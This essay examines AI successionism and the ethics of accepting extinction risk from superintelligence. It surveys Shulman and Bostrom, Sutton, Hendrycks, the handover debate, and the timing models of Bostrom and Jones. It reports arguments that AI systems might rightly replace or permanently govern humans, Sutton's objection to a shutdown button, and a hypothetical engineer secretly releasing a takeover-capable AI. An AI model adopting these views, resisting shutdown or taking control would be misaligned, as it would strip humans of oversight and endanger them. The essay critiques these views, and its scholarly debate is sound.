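In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom, two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how large the gain could be. They defined a "super-beneficiary" as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. The idea came from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued against utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that the theory seems to require everyone to be sacrificed to it. Shulman and Bostrom thought "monster" was an insulting name for beings that might exist.

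They listed nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Software is quick to copy, so a few digital minds could become billions within a human lifetime. They might also need little energy. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. On faster hardware, a digital mind might experience thousands of years in one calendar year.

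Digital minds might also enjoy life more intensely. Evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end a person's chances of having children, while no single meal improves those chances nearly as much. Engineers could design minds whose best pleasures are as strong as our worst pains and never become boring.

Other theories of wellbeing lead to similar results. If a good life consists of getting what one wants, engineers could build minds that want only for a red button to be pressed once. If it consists of things like knowledge and friendship, digital minds might have more of these than humans do. Someone who finds a universe of minds that are so easily satisfied pointless may reasonably conclude that the first theory is flawed, but that objection is harder to make about minds with deep friendships.

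*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that the list mixes individuals who gain more than any human with populations that gain more because they are large. This difference matters to a contractualist, who compares people's complaints one at a time, but not to a total utilitarian. A contractualist could deny that the claims of a billion ordinary digital minds together outweigh one person's claim to stay alive, but she would find it harder to refuse a single mind with an enormously strong claim.

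Shulman and Bostrom wrote that once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian who could count on everyone's compliance should give those beings everything and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". They presented this as an implication of a simple theory and did not recommend it.

They also warned non-utilitarians that ordinary liberal principles could lead in the same direction. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income after AI has taken their jobs. If digital minds have an equal right to the income and multiply quickly, each share could fall below what a human needs to buy food. If they have an equal right to vote, they would soon be a huge majority and could rewrite property law. To prevent this, humans would have to restrict digital minds' reproduction or deny them equal treatment, and the arguments for doing so sound uncomfortably similar to those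 people have used to defend slavery and racial supremacy.

The parent's person-affecting view gives her a good reason never to create such minds, since nobody is worse off for not having been created, and creating them might make her children worse off. But she has to act before super-beneficiaries exist, because once they do, they are among the people who count, and her view no longer gives her a reason to put humans first.

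### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, argues for succession without relying on wellbeing. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error, and won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that succession is inevitable. He said that no government or organization runs the world on behalf of all humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. In his view, the successors could be AI systems or AI-augmented humans.

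Sutton encouraged people to be glad about AI successors. He thinks designed beings are the next great stage in the universe's history, after stars, planets, and life. In his view, parents can have intelligent children without understanding intelligence, but engineers would understand the minds they built and could improve them. He said people can choose to be horrified by such beings or to take pride in them as offspring. In *The future of AI*, a February talk, Sutton (2026) said people should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

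His four steps, even if all correct, show only that succession will happen. Everyone's death is inevitable too, and that doesn't make murder acceptable. Sutton himself told Patel that some of the possible outcomes are bad. An international agreement would also try to change the first step, the lack of a world authority. If governments could jointly ban superintelligence and enforce the ban, that lack would no longer guarantee succession.

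Patel accepted the four steps but did not find them as reassuring as Sutton did. He said that the Nazis were human, yet people would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Kinship with our successors is therefore weak evidence that we can trust them with power. Sutton replied that most people have never had any say over atomic bombs or governments, and that he was open to change because he thought the present state of the world was "pretty bad".

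Sutton also objects to how people talk about controlling AI. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which quotes a *Wall Street Journal* essay, he asked whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who misbehaved. Asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that people might regard some of them more as citizens than as tools. But he also told Patel that any change should be voluntary, which would plainly rule out a massacre.

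Other prominent technologists have made similar remarks. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for "a biological bootloader", comparing humanity to the small program that starts a computer's main software. He didn't say what should happen to humans afterwards. Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) notes that many people took Musk to mean that machines should replace us, and Gary Marcus called the post terrifying.

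Sutton and the total utilitarian could disagree sharply about which successors would be good enough. Sutton doesn't mention happiness or consciousness in any of his four steps. A total utilitarian would consider the outcome a complete loss if the machines that inherited the universe were highly intelligent but felt nothing.

### A ten-thousandth for humanity

Shulman and Bostrom thought humans and digital minds could both do extremely well. They compared three ways of dividing resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. The human share in the last option is tiny, but they expected digital minds to create astronomical wealth. If the world became a million times richer, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times what people have today.

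They estimated that a total utilitarian would find the split about 99.99% as good as his favourite outcome, and that an ordinary person might find it at least 90% as good as hers. The table uses those figures for the split. For simplicity, the other entries assume that each sees almost no value in the other's favourite outcome.

| Who gets the resources | Value to the total utilitarian | Value to an ordinary person |
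|---|---|---|
| Humans get everything | 0 | 100 |
| Super-beneficiaries get everything | 100 | 0 |
| Super-beneficiaries get 99.99%, humans 0.01% | 99.99 | 90 |

Suppose the two are heading for a struggle that each has an even chance of winning. Each can expect a value of 50, so both do much better by agreeing to the split. The split doesn't require them to settle whose theory is right, and it insures each against being wrong. Shulman and Bostrom recommended the compromise partly for that reason, and partly out of respect for moral disagreement and political realism.

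Suppose there is a 50% chance that the bargain fails and the super-beneficiaries take everything once they exist. The ordinary person's expected value falls to 45, which is worse than the struggle, so she should refuse unless the deal has at least a 56% chance of holding. The utilitarian still expects almost exactly 100, and he gains 0.01 if the deal collapses. The ordinary person would therefore depend on a partner who has no reason, under his own theory, to spend anything on enforcing the deal.

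Shulman and Bostrom said that keeping the arrangement stable was harder than describing it. One suggestion was to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect humans and would design later generations to want the same. They asked whether shaping a mind's desires in advance would be wrong, as many people would think it was if parents genetically engineered a child's desires. They answered that a programmer has to give a digital mind some desires, so there is no natural default to respect. They also noted that societies already protect groups that are expensive to support, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

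The plan requires engineers to give AI systems motives that survive many generations of redesign, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. If engineers succeeded, the compromise might become an overlapping consensus, because the digital minds would keep it for their own moral reasons even once they were strong enough to break it. Otherwise, it would be a truce between humans and a much stronger party.

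### The charge of suicidal compassion

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, attacked this way of thinking in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), comparing humanity's share to a terrarium. In his view, the split shows what utilitarians care about most, because they would almost certainly choose the blissful AI systems over the humans if they could not have both.

He says the now-closed Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", meaning threats to intelligent life originating on Earth, including any AI systems humans create, from "hx-risk", meaning threats to humans. If humanity vanished and happy AI systems spread through the galaxy, that would be an enormous loss in terms of hx-risk but hardly any loss in terms of x-risk. Someone who spends their career reducing x-risk might therefore do little to prevent this.

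Hendrycks thinks utilitarians are more dangerous than accelerationists, who want to maximize intelligence, complexity and the use of energy. He counts Sutton as an accelerationist. Sutton once said it would be "OK" if humans went extinct, provided that we really were holding the universe back. People are wary of accelerationists because they sound callous, whereas utilitarians sound kind and can argue for their view openly at work.

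He concedes that perhaps none of these utilitarians would endorse human extinction, but his argument is about what they would do under uncertainty. Suppose the public votes to keep humans in charge of everything, and an engineer believes the vote will prevent trillions of happy digital lives. She might secretly release an AI system able to take over, accepting some risk that humans would later die out. Given the values in the table above, a utilitarian would prefer a small chance of the split, or of super-beneficiaries taking everything, to the certainty that humans get everything.

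His evidence about real people is weaker. Some of it is about marriages and past shared housing among people at AI companies and in effective altruism, which doesn't show what any of them think about extinction. He also cites Tom Davidson, a researcher who wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. As Hendrycks acknowledges, Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by a single person, and someone could prefer AI to a dictator without preferring it to a democracy. Matthew Adelstein is a better example. He has explicitly argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", which he considers more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly.

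As an alternative, Hendrycks recommends Eigenism, a theory on which people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. It allows parents to put their own children first and humans to put humans first. In the online discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, one effective altruist asked whether the theory would also justify favouring one's own sex or race. Hendrycks denies that it supports racism. The commenter replied by citing a figure from the paper that sets out Eigenism, which gives the family dog about 75% as much weight as all strangers from other cultures combined.

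Shulman and Bostrom had noticed another difficulty with theories of this kind six years earlier. An AI system that works with someone every day as an adviser or personal assistant may be closer to that person than a human stranger on the other side of the world. If closeness is what counts, people who spend their days with AI systems might favour them over most of humanity.

### Utilitarians who would refuse

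Many people who lean towards utilitarianism oppose replacing humans with AI. One commenter replying to Hendrycks noted that effective altruists worry about human extinction almost obsessively, and that a utilitarian might think AI systems can't have wellbeing, might suffer, or might fail to build a good future. Some of these doubts give humans much more protection than others.

Doubt about AI consciousness alone gives a utilitarian little reason to oppose replacing humanity with AI. Suppose a utilitarian thinks there is only a 1% chance that AI systems can feel anything, but that if they can, they would have a million times as much total wellbeing as humanity. The expected wellbeing from replacement is still ten thousand times greater. To avoid concluding that replacement is better, the utilitarian has to reject the million-fold estimate or refuse to gamble on small probabilities, and many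 utilitarians do one or the other.

The possibility that digital minds would suffer is a stronger argument against accepting human extinction. If they were as likely to be miserable as happy, and equally intensely, creating them would have no expected benefit. Another commenter argued that a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would pursue "arbitrary inscrutable goals" rather than anyone's wellbeing. So even someone who wants happy successors should want developers to solve the control problem first. Someone replied that such a system might happen to pursue its own wellbeing. That is possible, but it would depend on luck.

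Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about AI, objects to extinction on similar grounds. According to *Unpicking Extinction*, he thinks the complexity humans create is good in itself, and he expects the vast majority of possible AI designs to leave a universe with much less of it. His objection doesn't depend on preserving biological humans. Yudkowsky and the believer could oppose the same AI system equally strongly but disagree completely about one that was wonderful.

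A utilitarian also has a strong reason to wait. Humans who survive can create digital minds later, but digital minds may be unable or unwilling to bring humans back. If the future could last a billion years, a century's delay would use up one ten-millionth of it, and a slightly better chance of getting the decision right would be worth far more. But this argument supports only delay, so it would no longer apply once the utilitarian was confident about AI consciousness. It would weaken sooner if he thought that humans who stayed in charge would never let digital minds exist.

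Shulman and Bostrom appealed to moral uncertainty. Someone who thinks total utilitarianism is probably true may still give some weight to other theories. They thought it more plausible that such a person should reserve at least some resources for existing humans than that they should give all resources to super-beneficiaries. But they admitted that another way of handling the uncertainty leads to the second conclusion, because so much more is at stake if utilitarianism is true.

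Respect for rights can give utilitarians a firmer reason to object. Some think it wise never to violate rights, because people who kill for the greater good have so often been wrong about what it was. Others value rights for their own sake and are utilitarian only about the rest of morality. Neither group would release the AI system in Hendrycks's example, but neither would have a deep objection if humans chose to have no children and left the world to happier minds.

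The commenter who most disliked Hendrycks's essay complained that he treated his dislike of impartiality's implications as a refutation of it. The commenter compared this to slave owners disliking the implication that they should free their slaves. The comparison is fair but limited, because freeing slaves did not require the owners to die. People can believe that everyone's interests count equally without believing that anyone must give up their life to make room for someone happier.

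### How many people would accept it

The most specific figures come from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. According to AI Frontiers, he estimates that about 5% of AI professionals think humanity should accept extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and that about 10% are comfortable with it because they think AI will be morally superior and the universe would be better off.

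These are one person's estimates, not survey results. Hendrycks uses the 10% as evidence that utilitarian thinking is more common than accelerationism among the leaders of AI companies, but the figure covers AI professionals in general. It also isn't an estimate of how many are utilitarians. Someone could think AI systems will be morally superior because they will be more honest or less cruel than we are, without being a utilitarian.

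Most surveys don't measure whether people would find human extinction acceptable if AI successors replaced us. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Their answers show how likely they thought the outcome was, not whether they would find it acceptable. Fewer than a tenth of the people Coleman and colleagues surveyed called human extinction good, but the question didn't mention happy successors.

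AI staff may also be reluctant to answer truthfully. An employee of Musk's company xAI posted such views online and said he left because of his posts about AI philosophy. However, AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity and have often said so in public, according to openparliament.ca. Their remarks show that some people hold this view, but not how many.

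### Surviving without control

A larger group may accept permanent disempowerment while rejecting extinction. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a vision known in San Francisco as "handover", in which humans live on in comfort but a benevolent AI decides the direction of civilization. An employee of a leading AI company told Teslo that he didn't prefer this outcome but saw no alternative after superintelligence, and that it was much better than everyone dying.

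Others think it would be a good outcome. Teslo quotes an essay by the influential blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, once people had determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned. Alexander didn't explain who would have to be satisfied. Pope Leo would reject the plan because he opposes delegating decisions about life and freedom.

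In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), Connor Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, though Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before writing her essay. Williams adds that handover is extremely unpopular with the public.

Amodei denied in late November 2026 that he or Anthropic supported handover. Williams thinks the company's other statements suggest otherwise, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with what Amodei has said elsewhere. The AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak have also rejected handover. Mowshowitz agrees that people don't want it, but argues that no AI company has a better plan for what happens after superintelligence. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligence. If he is right,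 an executive who opposes both handover and a ban on superintelligence has not yet explained how humans would stay in control.

### What the word "human" would change

The believer and the successionist can both sign an aim that mentions only "extinction" while hoping for opposite futures. If the text said "human extinction", a successionist could no longer sign it sincerely. The change would probably lose few signatures. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise keeps a flourishing human population, so anyone who supports it can also oppose human extinction. The lost signatures would come from people who would let humans disappear entirely, and if Critch is roughly right, they are a small minority even within the industry.

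The term "human extinction" is ambiguous. Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people in Silicon Valley who reject AI successors still want "posthumans" to take over from our species. They hope to merge with machines or upload their minds to computers, so that the successors would be transformed versions of themselves. Such a person could sign a statement against human extinction and still look forward to a world with no human bodies. Even Sutton might sign, since he thinks we can choose to count AI systems as part of humanity.

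A text could exclude those readings by referring to biological humans. Yudkowsky might then think it protected the wrong thing, and people who hope to upload their minds could sign only if they were content for others to stay biological. Adding "permanent disempowerment" would probably lose more signatures than either change, because supporters of handover would not sign, and they may include many of the people working hardest to prevent extinction.

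Successionists can also be useful allies on narrower questions. The accelerationist Guillaume Verdon has called it counterproductive to stay anchored to the human form, and Hendrycks quoted him in September 2026 as an example of a successionist. Two months later, both men signed the statement against Anthropic.

A succession rule that forbids replacing or disempowering people without their consent might win back some of those whom the word "human" excludes. Sutton wants change to be voluntary, the parent wants nobody to kill her children, and utilitarians who respect rights would not force anyone out, so all of them could accept the rule. The believer could accept it too, but she would think it too weak because she doesn't believe humanity may consent to its own end. They would still have to decide whether consent requires a majority or everyone. People who voted no could still lose their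 future under majority rule, while requiring unanimity would let one person keep humans in charge permanently.

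## How much extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify

Two people who both want to avoid extinction can disagree about whether to build superintelligence this year or next. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but some of the people it might have saved die in the meantime. How much safer a year's delay must make superintelligence to be worthwhile depends on whose lives count.

### A year's delay

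Suppose a company is ready to launch a superintelligence. If it launches now, there is a 20% chance that everyone dies. If the launch succeeds, the system soon cures disease and ageing, and everyone alive can expect a very long life. The company could instead spend a year on safety work, during which each living person has a 1% chance of dying from the usual causes.

Let *p* be the probability of extinction if the company launches now, *m* each person's chance of dying during the year of delay, and Δ the amount by which the year's work reduces *p*. The parent from the earlier example counts only people who exist or will exist anyway, so she asks which choice gives the living a better chance of reaching that long life. If the company launches now, their chance is 1 − *p*, or 80%. If it waits, they have to survive both the year and the launch. Waiting is better if

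(1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + Δ) > 1 − *p*

which means that Δ must be greater than (1 − *p*)*m* / (1 − *m*). Here that is 0.8 × 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.008. The year has to cut the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points, from 20% to below 19.2%.

The total utilitarian cares about the whole future. Let *T* be the number of good years ahead if a launch now succeeds, say a million. Delay uses up one of them, so waiting is better if

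(1 − *p* + Δ)(*T* − 1) > (1 − *p*)*T*

which means that Δ must be greater than (1 − *p*) / (*T* − 1), or 0.8 / 999,999. A cut of about 0.00008 percentage points is enough, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the parent requires.

If waiting a year cut the risk by two percentage points, both would wait. If it cut the risk by half a point, the utilitarian would wait and the parent would launch. Of eight billion people, 80 million would die during the year, including 64 million who would have survived an immediate launch, but the safer launch would save only about 40 million.

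These inequalities leave out the value of the year people spend waiting, the children born during it, and the possibility that AI permanently disempowers people without killing them. Applying them also requires knowing *p* and Δ, and nobody knows either value.

For the utilitarian, the most important omission is the risk of extinction from other causes during the delay. Because of this risk, the utilitarian has no reason to wait for perfect safety. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics have about a 3% chance of destroying humanity's long-term potential within a century, or roughly 0.03% a year. If superintelligence would end this danger, a year's delay has to cut the AI risk by about 0.024 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is 300 times the earlier figure but still far less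 than the parent requires. Binder (2021) weighed the same two dangers in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised how easily accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) considers when to develop superintelligence from the point of view of people already alive. He compares developing it to risky heart surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. A better surgeon may become available, but the patient may die first. About 170,000 people die every day, so people already alive are not safe in a world without superintelligence either.

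His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. He assumes that with it, everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so any risk below 97% is acceptable. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

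The 97% figure depends on valuing 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. In later versions of the model, he values each extra year less than the one before and discounts the distant future. Both changes generally lead to longer waits.

When the launch can happen at any time, the best date depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk. The table gives some of his results for the basic timing model, before those adjustments.

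| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths if progress is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small.

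The formula behind the table is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)]

where *t* is the best wait in years, *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work shrinks the risk (about 0.105 for a 10% yearly reduction), *n* is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, and *p* and *m* mean the same as before. When the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

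Bostrom sets the annual death rate, *m*, at 2.5%, because a constant rate of one in forty gives people 40 more years on average. But among eight billion people, that rate means 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the 62 million that 170,000 deaths a day add up to. Most people die old, so fewer people would die during a short delay than a constant rate suggests. With a death rate of 1%, the same formula gives a wait of more than eight years instead of 8.1 months. Bostrom would still call that modest, a word he uses for waits of under ten years, but a government would find it very different advice from waiting 8.1 months.

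In his more elaborate models, he assumes that safety work goes fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can test it. The best course in these models is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Supporters of the 2025 call for a prohibition want to stop well before anyone builds the system.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help more. Development might move to less careful companies or countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive once it ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom makes no policy recommendation, and according to a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, factors the paper does not cover also matter for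 choosing the best date.

In 2003, Bostrom considered the same trade-off with future generations included, and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. The two analyses count different people's interests, so their results could differ this much even if his views on AI had not changed.

### Jones on growth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much existential risk a society should accept for economic growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and American estimates put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, or six times as much. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so a 10% gain justifies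 the risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, and society should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

At an extinction risk of 1% a year, the right time to stop using the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has run a 4% risk.

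In a second model, society takes the whole risk at once, as in the example of the company. Successful AI raises yearly growth from 2% to 10% and may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest extinction risk that would be worth taking.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
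| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Someone whose γ is 2 should refuse a 20% risk if AI would only make people richer, but accept it if AI would also double their lifespans. Even infinite wealth would raise the 4.9% limit only to 7.1%. Longer life makes much more difference because, in the model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra wealth does.

Jones also tried giving far more weight to the future in a version of the model where AI makes people infinitely rich. With γ at 2, this lowered the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stayed the same, but raised it from 30% to 91% if the death rate was halved.

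The 91% figure is compatible with a utilitarian waiting a year for a tiny improvement in safety, because the planner in Jones's model has to use the AI now or never. For that planner, refusing the AI means that every later generation lives a shorter life. If humanity can launch later, refusing today only delays the benefits. A utilitarian can therefore support a long pause and still oppose a permanent ban like the one Sanders and Casar proposed.

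Jones acknowledged that his model left out delay and spending on safety. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added both. In 2025, Houlden reported that a coding error had hidden some cases where a pause was best. Jones also treated a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He noted that many people would disagree, and that accounting for their view could lower the acceptable risk.

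### Consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström describes a taxi approaching a bridge that has started to open. The driver asks the passengers whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström points out that the head of an AI company, unlike the driver, has asked very few, if any, of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

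Scientists have taken a gamble like this before. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the first nuclear test, in 1945, might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but a report on the question said further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead without the consent of the people at risk.

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper on timing does not mention consent. But consent to a risk that everyone shares is hard to define. If each person has a veto, one refusal stops the launch, and the same rule would have stopped most large engineering projects. If a majority decides, the minority faces the risk without having agreed to it. Häggström would settle for a solid majority of the world's population. In the 2025 paper he also said that democratic consent would require elections in which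 AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed.

Someone who believes in strong individual rights could reject even that. On this view, a majority may tax a healthy person to pay for a hospital, but it may not impose a 20% chance of death on her so that others can live longer. The believer from the earlier example would object even to a unanimous vote.

The blogger Nicholas Decker considers such objections hypocritical. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argues that we put other people at risk whenever we drive to work or go out with a cold, and that anyone who discusses how much risk is too much has already accepted that consequences decide the matter. But the size of the risk matters a great deal. About 41,000 people a year die on American roads, roughly 0.012% of the population, so a 20% risk is about 1,600 times greater. Drivers and pedestrians also mostly share the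 benefits of roads. A defender of rights can limit the risk one person may impose on another without adding up everyone's gains, though Decker is right that she has to say roughly where the limit is.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI development their "Faust parameter". His own is 2%, and he would not halt development for a lower risk. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the cumulative risk of extinction would exceed 50% after 35 releases.

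Decker believes that everyone alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström thinks most people would find the offer absurd, even at a risk of 1%. Neither cites a survey. Most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted to halt work on superhuman AI, at least for now. That fits Häggström's guess better, but the pollsters did not ask whether people would risk death for a chance to live a thousand years.

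Contractualists would compare individual people's complaints about launching and about delaying. Suppose again that a year of safety work would cut the risk from 20% to 19.5%. Waiting would raise a healthy 20-year-old's chance of reaching a very long life by about 0.4 percentage points. For someone who is ill and has a 10% chance of dying within the year, waiting would lower the chance of reaching a very long life by about 7.6 points. If contractualists compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will die, the theory favours launching, because the ill person has a much stronger complaint and no number of young people's smaller complaints can outweigh it.

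Other contractualists compare what actually happens to people. Someone killed by the launch loses as much as someone who dies of cancer during the wait, so neither person has an obviously stronger complaint. Many would add that killing a person is worse than failing to save one, which favours waiting. Two contractualists could therefore agree on every probability and still give opposite advice.

### People who can't wait

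The result of the parent's inequality varies greatly with a person's age and health. In the table, the risk from launching now stays at 20%, and only a person's chance of dying during the year changes. The figure for young adults comes from Bostrom.

| Chance of dying within the year | Cut in extinction risk that makes waiting better for that person |
|---|---|
| 0.07% (healthy, early twenties) | 0.06 points |
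| 1% | 0.8 points |
| 10% | 8.9 points |
| 20% or more | No cut is enough |

The parent may therefore want a year's delay for her children's sake but an immediate launch for her mother's. People in the last row would do no better by waiting, even if the delay removed all danger from AI, because they are at least as likely to die during that year as in an immediate launch.

Poverty has a similar effect in Jones's model, because extra money is worth more to people who have little. If γ is 2, the average American should accept an extinction risk of up to 1.7% for each year of 10% growth. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much should accept less than 0.8%. The people with the most influence over AI policy are mostly healthy and well off, so they have unusually little to gain from rushing AI development.

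Bostrom thinks this strengthens the case for an earlier launch if society gives extra weight to the worst off. He rejects the view that someone who has lived about seventy years has had a full life. That view would give more weight to the interests of the young and favour a longer delay. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

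However, the poor gain from an early launch only if they receive the treatments. Bostrom notes that the leading country's citizens might benefit more than others, but leaves that question aside. Unequal access would hardly matter in his simplest model. A person with a 1% chance of getting the treatment, and 40 years to live without it, would expect about 43 years if the company launched at a 20% risk. Anyone who thinks that risk is clearly not worth taking probably values a small chance of 1,400 years less than the model does. They could also reasonably ask for guaranteed treatment before agreeing to any risk.

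Governments could also reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom says that if we became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. If a government delayed superintelligence and spent heavily on medical research, including research with less powerful AI, the old and the ill would lose much less from the delay, and their interests would be closer to those of the young.

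Preventing catastrophe also takes money that donors could have spent on poor people. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism then AMF* asks what anyone could say to a desperately poor person whose child may die because donors moved money from the Against Malaria Foundation to reducing existential risk. Any particular future person is extremely unlikely to exist, so on a contractualist view their claim to help is extremely weak, and the poor person's is much stronger. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* similarly finds contractualism largely incompatible with putting the very far future first.

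### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Some ways of preventing catastrophe require money rather than time, and people can support these without agreeing on how much future generations matter. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that the American government should spend much more on reducing the risk of catastrophe even if future people do not matter at all. They rely on cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use for rules on road safety and pollution. It values a small reduction in the risk of death by what citizens are willing to pay for it.

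They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. From Ord's estimates they calculate a 17% chance of at least one such catastrophe over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose measures including better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

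Shulman and Thornley assume that a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, so this cut lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. Of that, $517 billion goes to Americans already alive, and this share alone is more than the cost.

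The most doubtful number is the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley find it plausible that the whole set of measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours, but they do not derive this from evidence about each measure. Their calculation leaves some room for error, since a cut of about 0.06 points would still cover the cost, and they think 0.5 is a better estimate. However, they allow at most $10 billion of the total for AI, and most of the rest would go to preventing pandemics, so the result is weak evidence about how much to spend on AI safety in particular.

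Others doubt that the value of a life can be used this way. Tremlett (2025) hosted an online debate, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, in which the philosopher William MacAskill calculated that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all by 0.1 percentage points. Tremlett replied that agencies had designed values of a life for far smaller trade-offs. What people pay for a safer car may indeed be a poor guide to what they would pay to prevent everyone's death, though they might well pay more than that guide suggests.

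Shulman and Thornley think arguments based on future generations lead to demands voters would never accept. If the loss of those generations is overwhelmingly bad, a government should cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. They advise people who care most about the far future to support ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, because it would justify funding many of the measures those people want.

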